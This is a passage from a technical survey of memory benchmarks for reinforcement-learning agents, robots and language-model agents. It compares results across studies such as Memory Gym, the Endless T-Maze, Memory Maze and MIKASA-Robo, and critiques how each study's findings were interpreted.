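The model learns which states tend to come before a reward, whether or not they caused it. If an agent always passes a lamp on its way to the key, the model could credit the lamp for the reward. The model also works badly when events matter only in combination, because it adds up their separate contributions. With a red or blue key and two matching doors, a red key should raise the expected reward at the red door and lower it at the blue one. A single number $c$ for the red key can't do both if the gate is never negative. The model can learn that having a key is good, but the agent still has to remember the colour to choose the right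 door.

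## Small tests that isolate recall

Doubling Agent57's training window more than doubled its score on Solaris, but researchers can't tell from the score whether the agent remembered more, because the game also tests many other skills. A small diagnostic task removes most of those other demands. Its designer knows in advance what score an agent would get with perfect memory or by pure guessing, and can lengthen the delay or add a second cue without changing anything else. These tasks also run fast enough for researchers to repeat each experiment several times, which matters because results vary a lot between training runs.

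### One bit and a delay

The simplest tests come from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite. In its memory-length test, the agent sees a random bit at the first step and has to report it at the last. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing averages 0. Bsuite repeats the test at lengths of up to 100 steps and reports the share of lengths at which the agent clearly beats guessing. In a second test, the agent sees several bits and is only later told which one to report, so it has to remember them all.

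The agent's earlier actions change nothing, so it has nothing to explore, and the reward follows the answer immediately. If the agent fails, it either hasn't learned to store the bit or hasn't learned to use it. Success is less informative, because even a GRU with untrained recurrent weights passes at up to 128 steps, as described earlier.

### POPGym and its visible twins

POPGym has a wider range of tasks. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 15 environments of five kinds (diagnostic, control, noisy, game and navigation) that give the agent short lists of numbers instead of images so that it learns quickly. Besides the card tasks described earlier, they include games such as Battleship and Minesweeper. A low score in Battleship could mean that the agent forgot where it had fired or that it never learned to play.

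To separate the two, *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces ten small video games, each with one version that shows everything and one that hides some information. In Battleship, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. A hit earns a reward, a miss on a new square earns nothing, and firing at the same square again loses points. The visible version marks every past hit and miss, while the hidden version shows only the mark under the cursor. Count Recall adapts the card-counting task described earlier, and its visible version keeps all past cards on the screen. An agent that remembered everything in the hidden version could reconstruct what the visible version shows, so the best possible score is the same in both.

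Wang, He and colleagues use the two versions to split an agent's score into parts. The observability gap is how much an agent with memory loses when the information is hidden. The memory bias is how much adding the memory changes the score when everything is visible and there is nothing to remember. It follows that

$$\text{hidden score} = \text{visible score without memory} + \text{bias} - \text{gap}$$

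The easy version of Battleship shows why the split is useful. Gated Delta Net is a linear recurrence that can overwrite stored items.

| Memory | All marks visible | Marks hidden | Gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | | |
| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Gated Delta Net | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.50 |

The transformer did almost as badly with every mark on the screen as it did in the hidden game, so most of its trouble had nothing to do with recall. From the hidden scores alone, it would seem to have forgotten where it fired. Overall averages can mislead in the same way. Gated Delta Net and a simplified GRU called MinGRU had nearly identical average scores in the hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471, but Gated Delta Net's gap was smaller by 0.090 and its bias was worse by 0.091.

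Both measures can be misleading. A gap near zero can mean perfect recall, or that the agent learned nothing in either version. In Autoencode, every agent, including the one without memory, scored about 0.25 in both versions. In the hardest Battleship, the LRU agent scored 0.60 with the marks hidden and only 0.47 with them visible, a difference that forgetting can't explain. Wang, He and colleagues report that the average bias was negative for all seven memories they tested, and interpret this as a sign that adding memory lowers performance. For the LRU, that result depends on one game, Tetris, where the agent without memory scored between −0.57 and −0.21 and the LRU agent scored about −0.98. Averaged over the other nine games, the LRU agent scored about 0.02 higher than the agent without memory.

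### What the agents retained

Wang, He and colleagues then examined which past observations affected their trained agents' decisions. They measured how much a small change in each past image $o_t$ would change the agent's value estimates $Q$ at the current step $n$, and divided by the total over all images:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}$$

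In a visible game, the current image contains everything the agent needs, so ideally $\delta$ would be 1 for that image and 0 for the rest. Instead, images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share of the influence in every game and with every memory. This happened even though the current image could reach the policy directly, without passing through the memory. It also happened with two other training methods, and with a discount factor of 0, when the agent had only the next reward to predict. Wang, He and colleagues call this value smearing.

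Smearing needn't hurt an agent during ordinary play. In visible Battleship, an old image shows some of the same marks as the current one, so a network that reads them from the old image still gets them right. Smearing becomes a problem when something unusual enters the memory. Wang, He and colleagues took recorded episodes, added noise to a single image in each, and recomputed the agent's preferences. In a pole-balancing game, one noisy image could still change the preferred action 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few images of an episode also changed later preferences. The part of the network that processes single images received only ordinary images in that test, which points to the memory as the cause. These tests measured changes in the agents' preferences, not how many points the agents would have lost.

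### Tasks with a dial

The synthetic tasks of Wang, Li and colleagues change the memory requirement by known amounts, whereas game designers usually change several things at once when they make a level harder. In the family described earlier, each number is the fractional part of the sum of the previous $k$ numbers, so if $k = 2$, 0.4 and 0.7 are followed by 0.1. An episode lasts 64 steps, and the agent earns 1 point for predicting which eighth of the range the next number will fall in, so guessing is right one time in eight.

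When the task was to add up numbers, a simple recurrent network without gates did as well as an LSTM or slightly better. When Wang, Li and colleagues changed the task to adding up the squares of the numbers, the LSTM did clearly better. Both tasks required remembering over the same number of steps, so the difference must come from what the network has to compute with the remembered numbers.

Other variants of the task change the rule itself by giving the past numbers different weights. In one, the weights change every eight steps. In another, they depend on the first number of the episode and then stay fixed. The second lowered scores more, probably because the agent has to remember that first number throughout the episode.

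Another family blurs an ordinary task. If $s_t$ is the true state, the agent observes

$$z_t = s_t + w\, s_{t-1}$$

An agent that knows the previous state can use it to recover the current one exactly. An agent that relies on past observations must look further back as $w$ approaches 1. An observation from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.001 in the calculation when $w = 0.5$ and 0.54 when $w = 0.94$. Scores fell steadily as $w$ rose in a task where the agent had to name the interval containing $s_t$, but the decline was weaker in pole balancing. Agents found the task easier when the observation was the exact difference between successive states than when it was a partial difference. Increasing $w$ therefore doesn't always make a task harder if the task has shortcuts.

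### Memory Gym

Pleines and colleagues built Memory Gym, a set of three image-based tasks that test how agents cope as the amount to remember grows. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent stands still while the screen shows ten movement commands, then must carry them out in order, earning 0.1 for each. One mistake ends the episode. In Mystery Path, the agent follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off, so it must remember both the route and its earlier mistakes. In Searing Spotlights, the agent moves through a dark room, where it must avoid roaming lights that reduce its health, collect a coin and find the exit.

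Each task also has an endless version that gets harder as the agent succeeds. Endless Mortar Mayhem shows one new command each round, and the agent has to carry out all the commands shown so far. The path in Endless Mystery Path never ends, and Endless Searing Spotlights replaces each collected coin with another, visible for only six frames.

Pleines and colleagues compared a GRU with a Transformer-XL, both trained with PPO over five runs per task. Some agents, including both in Endless Searing Spotlights, also learned to reconstruct the current image from their memory's output.

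| Task | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem, 10 commands | 4.2 to 6.2 commands | All 10 with reconstruction, 1.3 to 5 without |
| Mystery Path | Solved | Solved with less experience |
| Searing Spotlights | Solved with less experience | Solved reliably only with reconstruction |
| Endless Mortar Mayhem | 115 commands | 17 commands |
| Endless Mystery Path | 26 tiles | 20 tiles |
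| Endless Searing Spotlights | 23.9 coins | 6.7 coins |

The transformer therefore did better on two of the three finite tasks, though its advantage on Mystery Path disappeared when Pleines and colleagues compared the models by computing time instead of experience. Averaged over the three finite tasks, the transformer completed 99% with reconstruction and 56% without it, while the GRU completed 83% without it. The GRU did better than the transformer on all the endless tasks.

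The gap between the GRU and the transformer in Endless Mortar Mayhem is smaller than their scores of 115 and 17 commands make it look. At about 24 steps per command, the reported episode lengths fit a count that includes every repeated command. An agent that completes lists of one through five commands has already executed 15. So the transformer failed on lists of about six commands, and the GRU on lists of about fifteen.

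The transformer could handle ten commands in the finite version, so limited memory capacity can't be the main reason it managed only six here. One difference is that the first command leaves the transformer's direct window of 256 steps at about the end of the fourth round. After that, the agent has to rely on information passed between layers or on its own later moves. But windows of 384 and 512 steps didn't close the gap, and neither did larger networks. Stronger training signals helped more, so the same network could evidently retain more than it had learned to with ordinary training. When Pleines and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict the next correct position, which an agent wouldn't normally know, it reached 36 commands. Adding a higher final learning rate and direct information about the time raised this to 47 at best.

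### The Endless T-Maze

Memory Gym's endless tasks increase how much the agent must remember. In the Endless T-Maze of Shchendrigin and colleagues, the agent needs to remember only one bit at a time, but that bit keeps changing. The agent walks through a series of corridors. At the start of each, it sees a left or right cue for one step, and the cue applies only to the next junction. It also sees its position in the corridor at every step, so it always knows when it has reached the end. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn, and −0.01 for each step along the way. An episode counts as a success only if every turn is correct.

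Of the five agents, one had no memory and the others used an LSTM, Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) or the Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL). All corridors had the same length in half the tests and random lengths up to a maximum in the other half. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Corridors | Length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing at each turn |
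|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 17 | 24 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 61 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 16 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 52 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 83 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | up to 5 | 100 | 92 | 55 | 47 | 26 | 50 |
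| 3 | up to 5 | 100 | 43 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 5 | up to 5 | 100 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | up to 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | up to 10 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 57 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 | up to 10 | 98 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | up to 10 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | up to 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

FFM did at least as well as the LSTM in seven of the eight tests with fixed corridor lengths, but its performance dropped sharply when several corridors had random lengths. Its traces fade on a schedule and encode their age. When the lengths are fixed, the latest cue is always the same age at the junction, so the agent can learn to look for a trace of that age. With random lengths, it has to work out which trace is newest, which it may not have learned to do.

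Some scores are too low to be explained by forgetting alone. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses would succeed half the time in a single corridor, but the agent without memory succeeded only about 25% of the time when the corridor's length was random. FFM succeeded in none of the episodes with three corridors of up to 10 steps, where guessing would succeed in one out of eight. These agents must have been failing to reach junctions or turning too early. The rewards provide little incentive to reach the junction and guess, since a guess earns 0 on average and the walk incurs a small penalty.

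Differences in training may also explain part of the LSTM's lead. All agents had 2 million steps of experience, but Shchendrigin and colleagues trained them with three software packages and different settings. By their listed settings, the LSTM went through about 977 rounds of collecting experience and learning from it, GTrXL about 122, and FFM and SHM about 31 each. The LSTM's bonus for varied actions was also initially a hundred times larger than the others'. The researchers tuned each agent separately, so the settings may have suited each one, but the results still reflect differences in training as well as memory.

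Shchendrigin and colleagues state that each figure averages ten independent runs, and they give standard errors of up to 0.31. Those two statements can't both be right. For a success rate between 0 and 1, the standard error over $n$ runs is largest when half the runs succeed completely and half fail completely:

$$\text{SE}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With ten runs, the standard error of a success rate can be at most 0.17, but eight entries in the table exceed that. The LSTM's result of 0.69 ± 0.31 is possible only with three runs or fewer. Three runs would give this result if two were perfect and the third succeeded 7% of the time. The large contrasts, such as 100% against 0%, are probably reliable, but differences such as 83% against 73% could be due to a single bad run.

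### Do gates explain the LSTM's success?

Shchendrigin and colleagues suspected that the LSTM did well because its gates let it clear an old cue. They trained two more PPO agents on corridors of fixed length, one with a GRU and one with a simple recurrent network without gates, then tested all three agents with different numbers and lengths of corridors. The ungated network succeeded in only a few of these tests. The GRU generalized to different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, to different lengths. The LSTM generalized best to new lengths.

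This supports the idea that gates help, though the three networks also differ in other ways. It doesn't explain why SHM failed. As described earlier, SHM can erase parts of its memory in response to the current input, although Shchendrigin and colleagues write that it has no explicit way to forget. It could have cleared the old cue but didn't learn to do so reliably.

### Color-Cubes

Their other task, Color-Cubes, requires the agent to update several facts and keep the rest. The agent moves around a grid containing coloured cubes and must find and interact with the one that has the target colour. It sees the cubes' colours and positions at the start of each phase and again whenever a cube teleports. In between, it has to rely on memory. After each success, the collected cube moves and the target changes.

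The Trivial level has one cube and one phase. GTrXL, FFM and SHM succeeded every time, the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time, and the agent without memory never succeeded. The Medium level has three cubes and three phases on a 5 by 5 grid. The Extreme level is the same, except that updates after a teleport leave out the colours, so the agent has to work out which cube moved. All five agents scored zero on both levels.

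Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude from the zeros that the memories can't update selectively. The settings for Medium make that doubtful. On each step without a success, a cube teleports with a probability of 0.3, and the agent then sees every colour and position again. This happens about every three steps, so the agent seldom has to remember a layout for long. The agents may instead have failed to learn to search, or to chain three searches together, since success requires completing all three phases. Testing them on a version with everything permanently visible, like those in POPGym Arcade, or counting the phases they complete would show which explanation is right.

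### 1,500 steps or five?

Ni and colleagues' transformer recalled a cue after 1,500 steps in the Passive T-Maze, while Shchendrigin and colleagues' transformer did no better than guessing in a single five-step corridor. The tasks are nearly the same, but the studies differ in almost every other way.

| | Ni and colleagues | Shchendrigin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Plain transformer, 128 numbers wide | Gated Transformer-XL, 512 numbers wide |
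| Window | Whole episode | 100 past steps |
| Training | Action values, as in DQN, learned from stored episodes | PPO, on fresh experience only |
| Exploration | Random moves at a rate of $1/T$ | A small bonus for varied actions |
| Wrong turn | No reward | −1 |
| Delay in the corridor | Up to −1 in total | −0.01 per step |

The 100-step window isn't the cause, because it covers the whole ten-step corridor. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that transformers are unstable when rewards are sparse, and point to GTrXL's perfect score in Trivial Color-Cubes, where rewards are frequent. But a reward after five steps is hardly sparse. GTrXL's success rate of about 50% also suggests that it usually reached the junction, so it had plenty of chances to learn which turn led to the reward. A lack of training can't fully explain the result either, since FFM trained for even fewer rounds and succeeded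 every time.

The failure seems to come from how this agent learned under these particular settings. PPO can work, because Pleines and colleagues also used it and their transformer recalled ten commands in episodes of 274 steps. GTrXL itself completed ten five-step corridors in a row in 61% of episodes, which is almost impossible by guessing.

Such a failure can be misleading. When recurrent agents failed in Searing Spotlights, Pleines and colleagues first suspected that the moving lights disrupted recurrent memory. The actual cause was a routine step in PPO that rescales the estimates of how much better each action was than expected. In a version of the task with everything visible, turning off this step alone raised the GRU agent's success rate from 43% to 100%.

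The success at 1,500 steps shows that a transformer trained from reward can retain one bit that long, while in the failure at five steps, one combination of transformer, algorithm and settings did not learn a much easier task. Neither result is enough to rank transformers against recurrent networks in general. That would require running both transformers in both mazes with the same algorithm and tuning effort.

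### Which test for which question

| Question | Suitable test | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| How long can the agent keep a cue? | Bsuite's memory-length test, Passive T-Maze | Delay |
| How much can it store? | Bsuite's test with several bits | Number of bits |
| Can it keep items in order? | Autoencode, Mortar Mayhem | Length of the list |
| Can it replace an outdated cue? | Endless T-Maze with random lengths | Number of corridors |
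| Is memory the reason it fails? | POPGym Arcade | Whether the information stays visible |

Some popular tests increase both how much an agent must remember and how long it must remember it. At harder levels, RepeatPrevious requires the agent to recall a card from further back, so the agent must also store more cards. Endless Mortar Mayhem lengthens both the list of commands and the time since each command appeared. Such tests can rank agents by overall ability, but finding out which limit an agent has reached requires a test that changes only one factor.

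## Tests in 3D worlds, robot tasks and long games

In the previous section's tests, an agent has to do little besides remember a cue or a short list. A robot in a kitchen or a player in a 3D maze has to recognise objects from different angles, keep track of its own position and remember many facts at once. Richer tests check whether memory still works under those conditions. But an agent can fail them for many more reasons, so a low score is weaker evidence of poor memory.

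Poor vision is one such reason. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) is a simulated psychology laboratory inside DeepMind Lab, a 3D game world. Both agents and people can use it to take tests that psychologists give to people, such as finding a target among other shapes or noticing a change between two images. Leibo and colleagues used what they learned about the vision of one agent, UNREAL, to add a simple model of foveal vision, which gives the centre of the image more detail than the edges. This raised UNREAL's scores considerably, both in Psychlab and on ordinary DeepMind Lab tasks. An agent that misses a change between two images may therefore have forgotten the first image or never have seen it clearly.

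### DeepMind's memory task suite

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* presents 13 tasks. Four are from PsychLab, and the other nine take place in 3D rooms. In four of those nine, the agent looks for a difference between two rooms. In another four, it has to find its way back to a goal, and in the last it works out the order of a chain of objects from neighbouring pairs.

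Comparing two versions of the room task shows whether an agent fails at remembering or at looking. Each room contains two blocks, and one block has a different colour in the second room. A corridor between the rooms can delay the agent for ten seconds. In the passive version, the first room's blocks stand right beside the corridor, so the agent always sees them, and an LSTM agent averaged 0.95 out of 1 in training. In the basic version, the agent can walk past without looking, and the LSTM agent averaged 0.46, the same as a memoryless agent. It could remember the colours but hadn't learned to look at them, much like the agents that failed the Active T-Maze. The suite's full agent, which adds a searchable store and extra training to predict upcoming observations, averaged 0.90.

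The suite also tests agents on levels they haven't trained on. Agents train on a small and a large version of each task, and each task has two held-out levels. One is meant to be medium-sized and the other is larger than anything in training. Both also change what the agent sees, for example by using new colours or images. The table gives average scores over all 13 tasks, scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100.

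| Agent | Training levels | Medium, new appearance | Extra large, new appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |
| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| LSTM, store and prediction | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

The full agent lost 37 points on the medium levels, which should be no harder to remember than the training levels, and only four more on the extra-large ones. Most of the loss seems to come from the new appearance. In the task of noticing a change, the full agent scored 49 in training, 42 with new colours and delays of 16 or 32 seconds, and 43 with new colours and delays of 130 to 250 seconds. A test with old colours and long delays would settle the question, but the suite doesn't include one. The training scores are also slightly inflated, because they come from each agent's best stretch of training.

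In the same task, the LSTM agent scored about 26 in training, roughly half the human score, which is what an agent would score by guessing between two answers. Adding the store made no difference, but adding the prediction training alone raised the score to 48. This fits earlier evidence from MERLIN that reward is a poor guide to what an agent should record.

### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces the Memory Maze, a test that requires many facts and is designed so that memory, not exploration, limits the score. The agent sees a randomly generated maze from eye level. The maze contains three to six coloured objects, and the border of the image matches the colour of the one the agent must find next. Touching that object earns 1 point, and the border then changes to show a new target. The walls and objects stay in place for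 the whole episode, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest path to each target instead of searching again every time. The agent sometimes starts close to the right object, which makes it easy to begin learning.

The table gives scores after 100 million training steps, averaged over five runs. IMPALA is an LSTM agent that learns directly from reward. Dreamer learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model.

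| | 9 by 9 | 11 by 11 | 13 by 13 | 15 by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Agent that is given the map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained on object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

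The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes of each size after some practice and reached about 75% of the score possible with a map. This player found the first few objects slowly and the rest much faster, as should happen in a test of memory.

Two changes to Dreamer also suggest that memory limits its performance. Dreamer normally trains on sequences of 48 steps, or 12 seconds of play, and starts each from an empty state. Carrying the state over from one sequence to the next raised its score in every maze size. Training the network to report the objects' locations raised the score again, and the agent then matched the human in the 11 by 11 maze. That extra training may also have taught the network to judge distances and directions better, so improved memory may not explain all of the second gain. Pasukonis and colleagues did not have a memoryless agent play the mazes,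 so it is unclear how much of IMPALA's score of 17.7 in the largest maze an agent could get by wandering.

Pasukonis and colleagues also measured memory without using rewards. They trained several networks to model recorded walks through the mazes and then froze them. A second network, called a probe, received the frozen network's internal state and the agent's position and direction, and was trained to draw the map of walls. Because the probe's training couldn't change the frozen network, the probe could extract only information already in that network's state. They scored the second half of each 1,000-step walk, so that the network had 500 steps of observations of the maze before scoring began.

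A guess that ignores the walk gets 80.8% of the cells right in the small maze, since few cells differ between layouts. A probe that saw only the current image got 84.1%, Dreamer's model with the state carried over got 94.0%, and a network trained specifically to draw the map got 99.7%. In the 15 by 15 maze, the image-only probe got 78.7%, Dreamer's model 80.5% and the specially trained network 88.5%. Dreamer's model thus closed about 60% of the gap between the image-only probe and the specially trained network in the small maze, but less than 20% in the large one. Dreamer's scores in play follow the same pattern. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that IMPALA did better in large mazes because learning from reward lets it ignore irrelevant details, whereas Dreamer tries to remember everything it sees.

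Later agents have closed much of the gap. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) introduced R2I, an agent that also learns a model of its environment but uses a state-space memory. After 400 million steps, it outscored the human player in every maze size except 15 by 15. Longer training alone explains some of the progress, since IMPALA's score in the largest maze rose from 17.7 to 27.7 over the same number of steps. An agent that beats the human player can still improve, because the player scored about a quarter less than is possible with a map.

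Researchers can also keep the maze but make it much easier to see. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a flat version in which the agent sees the 3 by 3 cells around it from above. An agent that does well in the flat version but badly in 3D probably has trouble with perception or with tracking its own position.

### Robots that have to remember

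In *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues present MIKASA-Robo, a set of 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table. They sort the tasks into four kinds:

| Kind of memory | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Touch the cup that hides a ball |
| Spatial | Move a cube, then return it to where it was |
| Sequential | Touch coloured cubes in the order they appeared |
| Capacity | Touch every colour from a set, in any order |

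In RememberColor, an object task, the robot sees one coloured cube at steps 0 to 4 and an empty table at steps 5 to 9. At step 10, three, five or nine cubes of different colours appear, and the robot has to touch the one that matches and stay in contact for a tenth of a second. The episode ends after 60 steps. The empty interval is short, but the robot also has to remember the colour while it reaches for the cube.

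Cherepanov and colleagues first trained a memoryless PPO agent that received the hidden facts as well as the visible ones. It solved all 32 tasks every time, so the movements can be learned. They then tested agents that received either camera images alone or camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes in RememberColor.

| Agent | 3 colours | 5 colours | 9 colours |
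|---|---|---|---|
| Touching one cube at random | 33 | 20 | 11 |
| PPO with an LSTM | 100 | near 0 | near 0 |
| PPO without memory | 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| RATE, a transformer with recurrent memory | 65 | 13 | 9 |
| Imitation without memory | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| OpenVLA, 8 actions at a time | 59 | 16 | 6 |
| OpenVLA, 4 actions at a time | 21 | 9 | 8 |

The LSTM clearly helps with three colours. Forgetting does not easily explain its collapse at five, because remembering one of five colours takes 2.3 bits instead of 1.6, and a robot that forgot the colour but touched any one cube would still succeed a fifth of the time. The agent must have had trouble learning to reach for a cube at all. Both PPO agents also had dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress such as moving the gripper closer. When they were rewarded only for success, neither learned even the three-colour version.

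OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has no memory of earlier steps, yet it did far better than chance with three colours when it planned eight actions at a time. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a long plan made while the cue is visible can replace memory. But if the plans run back to back from step 0, the first one ends at step 7, before the choice appears. That plan could still leave the arm in a position that depends on the colour, and the model could then infer the colour from later camera images.

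RATE, the imitation agent and three other methods each learned from 1,000 recorded successes per task. All five scored zero on all nine tasks that involve sets or sequences of colours, even with only three colours. A set of three colours takes few bits to store, but the robot also has to make three correct touches in one episode, so a score of zero doesn't show whether it failed to remember the colours or to make the touches.

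Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (*MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, 2026) extended the set to 90 tasks with written instructions. Ten of these tasks keep the cue visible as a control. The team trained π0.5, a model without memory, on 14 of the tasks, and it succeeded 21% of the time. On the seven that require a choice between equally likely options, it succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes, while a robot that moved perfectly and guessed would average 35. Without this comparison, a success rate near 20% could be mistaken for evidence of weak memory.

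The same work reports a more direct comparison from a related project, μVLA, which trained a version of OpenVLA with and without a small recurrent memory. The memory raised the average success rate from 42% to 84% on five training tasks and from 7% to 23% on 18 tasks not used in training. *MemoryVLA* (2025), which instead retrieves features of past images from a store, reports an average gain of 11.8% over the previous best model on five of the original MIKASA-Robo tasks, and 41% on the one with the hidden ball.

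Robots that move around do much worse. Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, put a wheeled robot in a simulated kitchen without a map or any direct reading of its position. In one task, the robot closes one of four drawers, takes an apple to a plate at the far end of the counter, and then has to reopen the same drawer. They trained five models with memory and one without on 1,000 demonstrations per task and ran each 100 times on all six tasks. The best model, HAMLET, succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the model without memory. HAMLET beat that model on three tasks, so its memory seems to help. No model succeeded on the other three, including the drawer task. The simulator makes grasping easier by attaching a held object to the gripper, but the robot still has to drive, aim and handle drawers for minutes at a time, and any of these could have caused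 the complete failures.

### Craftax

Long games require even more skills besides memory. In Crafter, a 2D survival game, the player gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights monsters in a new world each time. The player sees only the surrounding area, so remembering the way back to water or a cave should help. But the screen also shows what the player is carrying, so an agent can read much of its progress from the current image.

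Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster, and extended it into a harder game, Craftax. A PPO agent averaged 90% of the best possible reward in Craftax-Classic after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) learned a model of the game and reached 67% after a million steps, compared with 53% for DreamerV3. Scores on this game therefore depend heavily on how long an agent trains and how well it uses its experience.

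If a PPO agent with an LSTM trained on Craftax for many billions of steps and earned a high score, the score wouldn't show how much the LSTM had contributed. The LSTM might have helped by keeping track of places outside the agent's view, but such a long run would also give the agent far more practice at fighting, crafting and finding its way. Estimating the LSTM's contribution would require a second run with the same length and settings but no recurrent state in the policy. Even the difference between the two scores wouldn't measure recall alone, because adding a memory can change an agent's score when it has nothing to remember, as the visible games in POPGym Arcade showed.

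### Notes, programs and messages in Minecraft

In long games, language-model agents can write down what they need to remember, so much of their memory lies outside the network. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four such agents the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

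Each agent acted by writing a short program for its character and reading the text that came back. When that text grew too long, the system condensed it, and the agent could lose details. The agents kept information in several other places:

- **Notes.** Each agent had private notes and access to notes shared by the team. Their instructions asked them to record lessons there, along with anything that had to survive condensing.
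- **Programs.** Functions and values could stay in place from one program to the next. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent found a quirk in the crafting commands, and a function that works around it appears in 655 programs by all four agents.
- **Messages.** When one agent drowned with all twelve items needed to open the last portal, that agent and another each sent a teammate the exact spot and the time at which the items would vanish. The teammate collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

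A program could also store a single measurement. One agent searched for the underground stronghold by throwing two objects, which fly towards the stronghold, from two different places. It wrote the position and direction of the first throw as numbers into the program for the second, which computed where the two lines of flight cross. The computed point was 43 metres from the portal room.

It is hard to say how much the shared notes mattered, because Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and report none without the shared memory. The agents already knew a lot about Minecraft from training and could read a lot at once. They processed about 1.35 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in roughly 24,000 calls to the model, which is about 56,000 per call. Recent facts were therefore often still in an agent's input without any notes. Faldor and colleagues also mention a project in which a single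 Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. This shows that killing the dragon doesn't require a team's shared notes, though such tools may spare an agent from having to learn much of what the Gemini agents had to write down.

### Controlled tests with language-model agents

Many tests of these agents' memory consist of questions about an earlier conversation or task, but an agent can answer correctly and still fail to use the fact when it acts. *MemoryArena* (2026) therefore links tasks across several sessions, so that the agent needs what it learned in earlier ones to complete later ones. *WorldMemArena* (2026) divides the use of memory into four stages and labels which facts matter in each session, which later change and which are distractions, so researchers can see at which stage a memory fails. *MemoWM* (2026) uses the web tasks from WorldMemArena but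 scores the accuracy of answers, so its results measure recall rather than success in acting.

Some tests that switch an agent's memory on and off have found little benefit from it. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a small coding agent, Gemma 4 31B, whose system condenses the conversation when it gets too long. In 16 runs without added memory, the agent made 83 exact repeats of earlier commands, questions or file readings, 53 of them after condensing, which suggests forgetting. Reminding the agent of its last finding after each condensing had no measurable effect on how many tasks it solved, and the difference changed direction in a planned extension of the experiment. The paper also cites VibeMemBench, another 2026 test, in which 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory did no better than the model alone. One likely reason is that a coding agent can reread a file if it forgets what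 was in it.

Memory systems' scores differ more when the agent starts a new session than within a single session. *AstroMemBench* (2026) compares six systems for agents that control simulated spacecraft, on six types of task, such as inspecting a target or moving cargo. Within one session, five of the systems scored between 76 and 84 on every type. In a new session, Mem0, a system built for long-term storage, scored between 62 and 67, while the weakest of the five, Pi, scored between 17 and 23.

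## Checking that an agent used its memory

An agent can pass a memory test without remembering anything, and it can fail one with a perfectly good memory. A researcher can tell these cases apart with a series of checks:

1. Train a memoryless agent on the task. Its score is the floor.
2. Train an agent that sees the full state, or at least everything a perfect memory would contain. Its score is the ceiling.
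3. Measure the gap between the two. If there is none, the task can't show whether an agent remembers.
4. Train the agent under test with the same settings, and see where its score falls in the gap.
5. Lengthen the delay between the cue and the decision, and see when the score drops.
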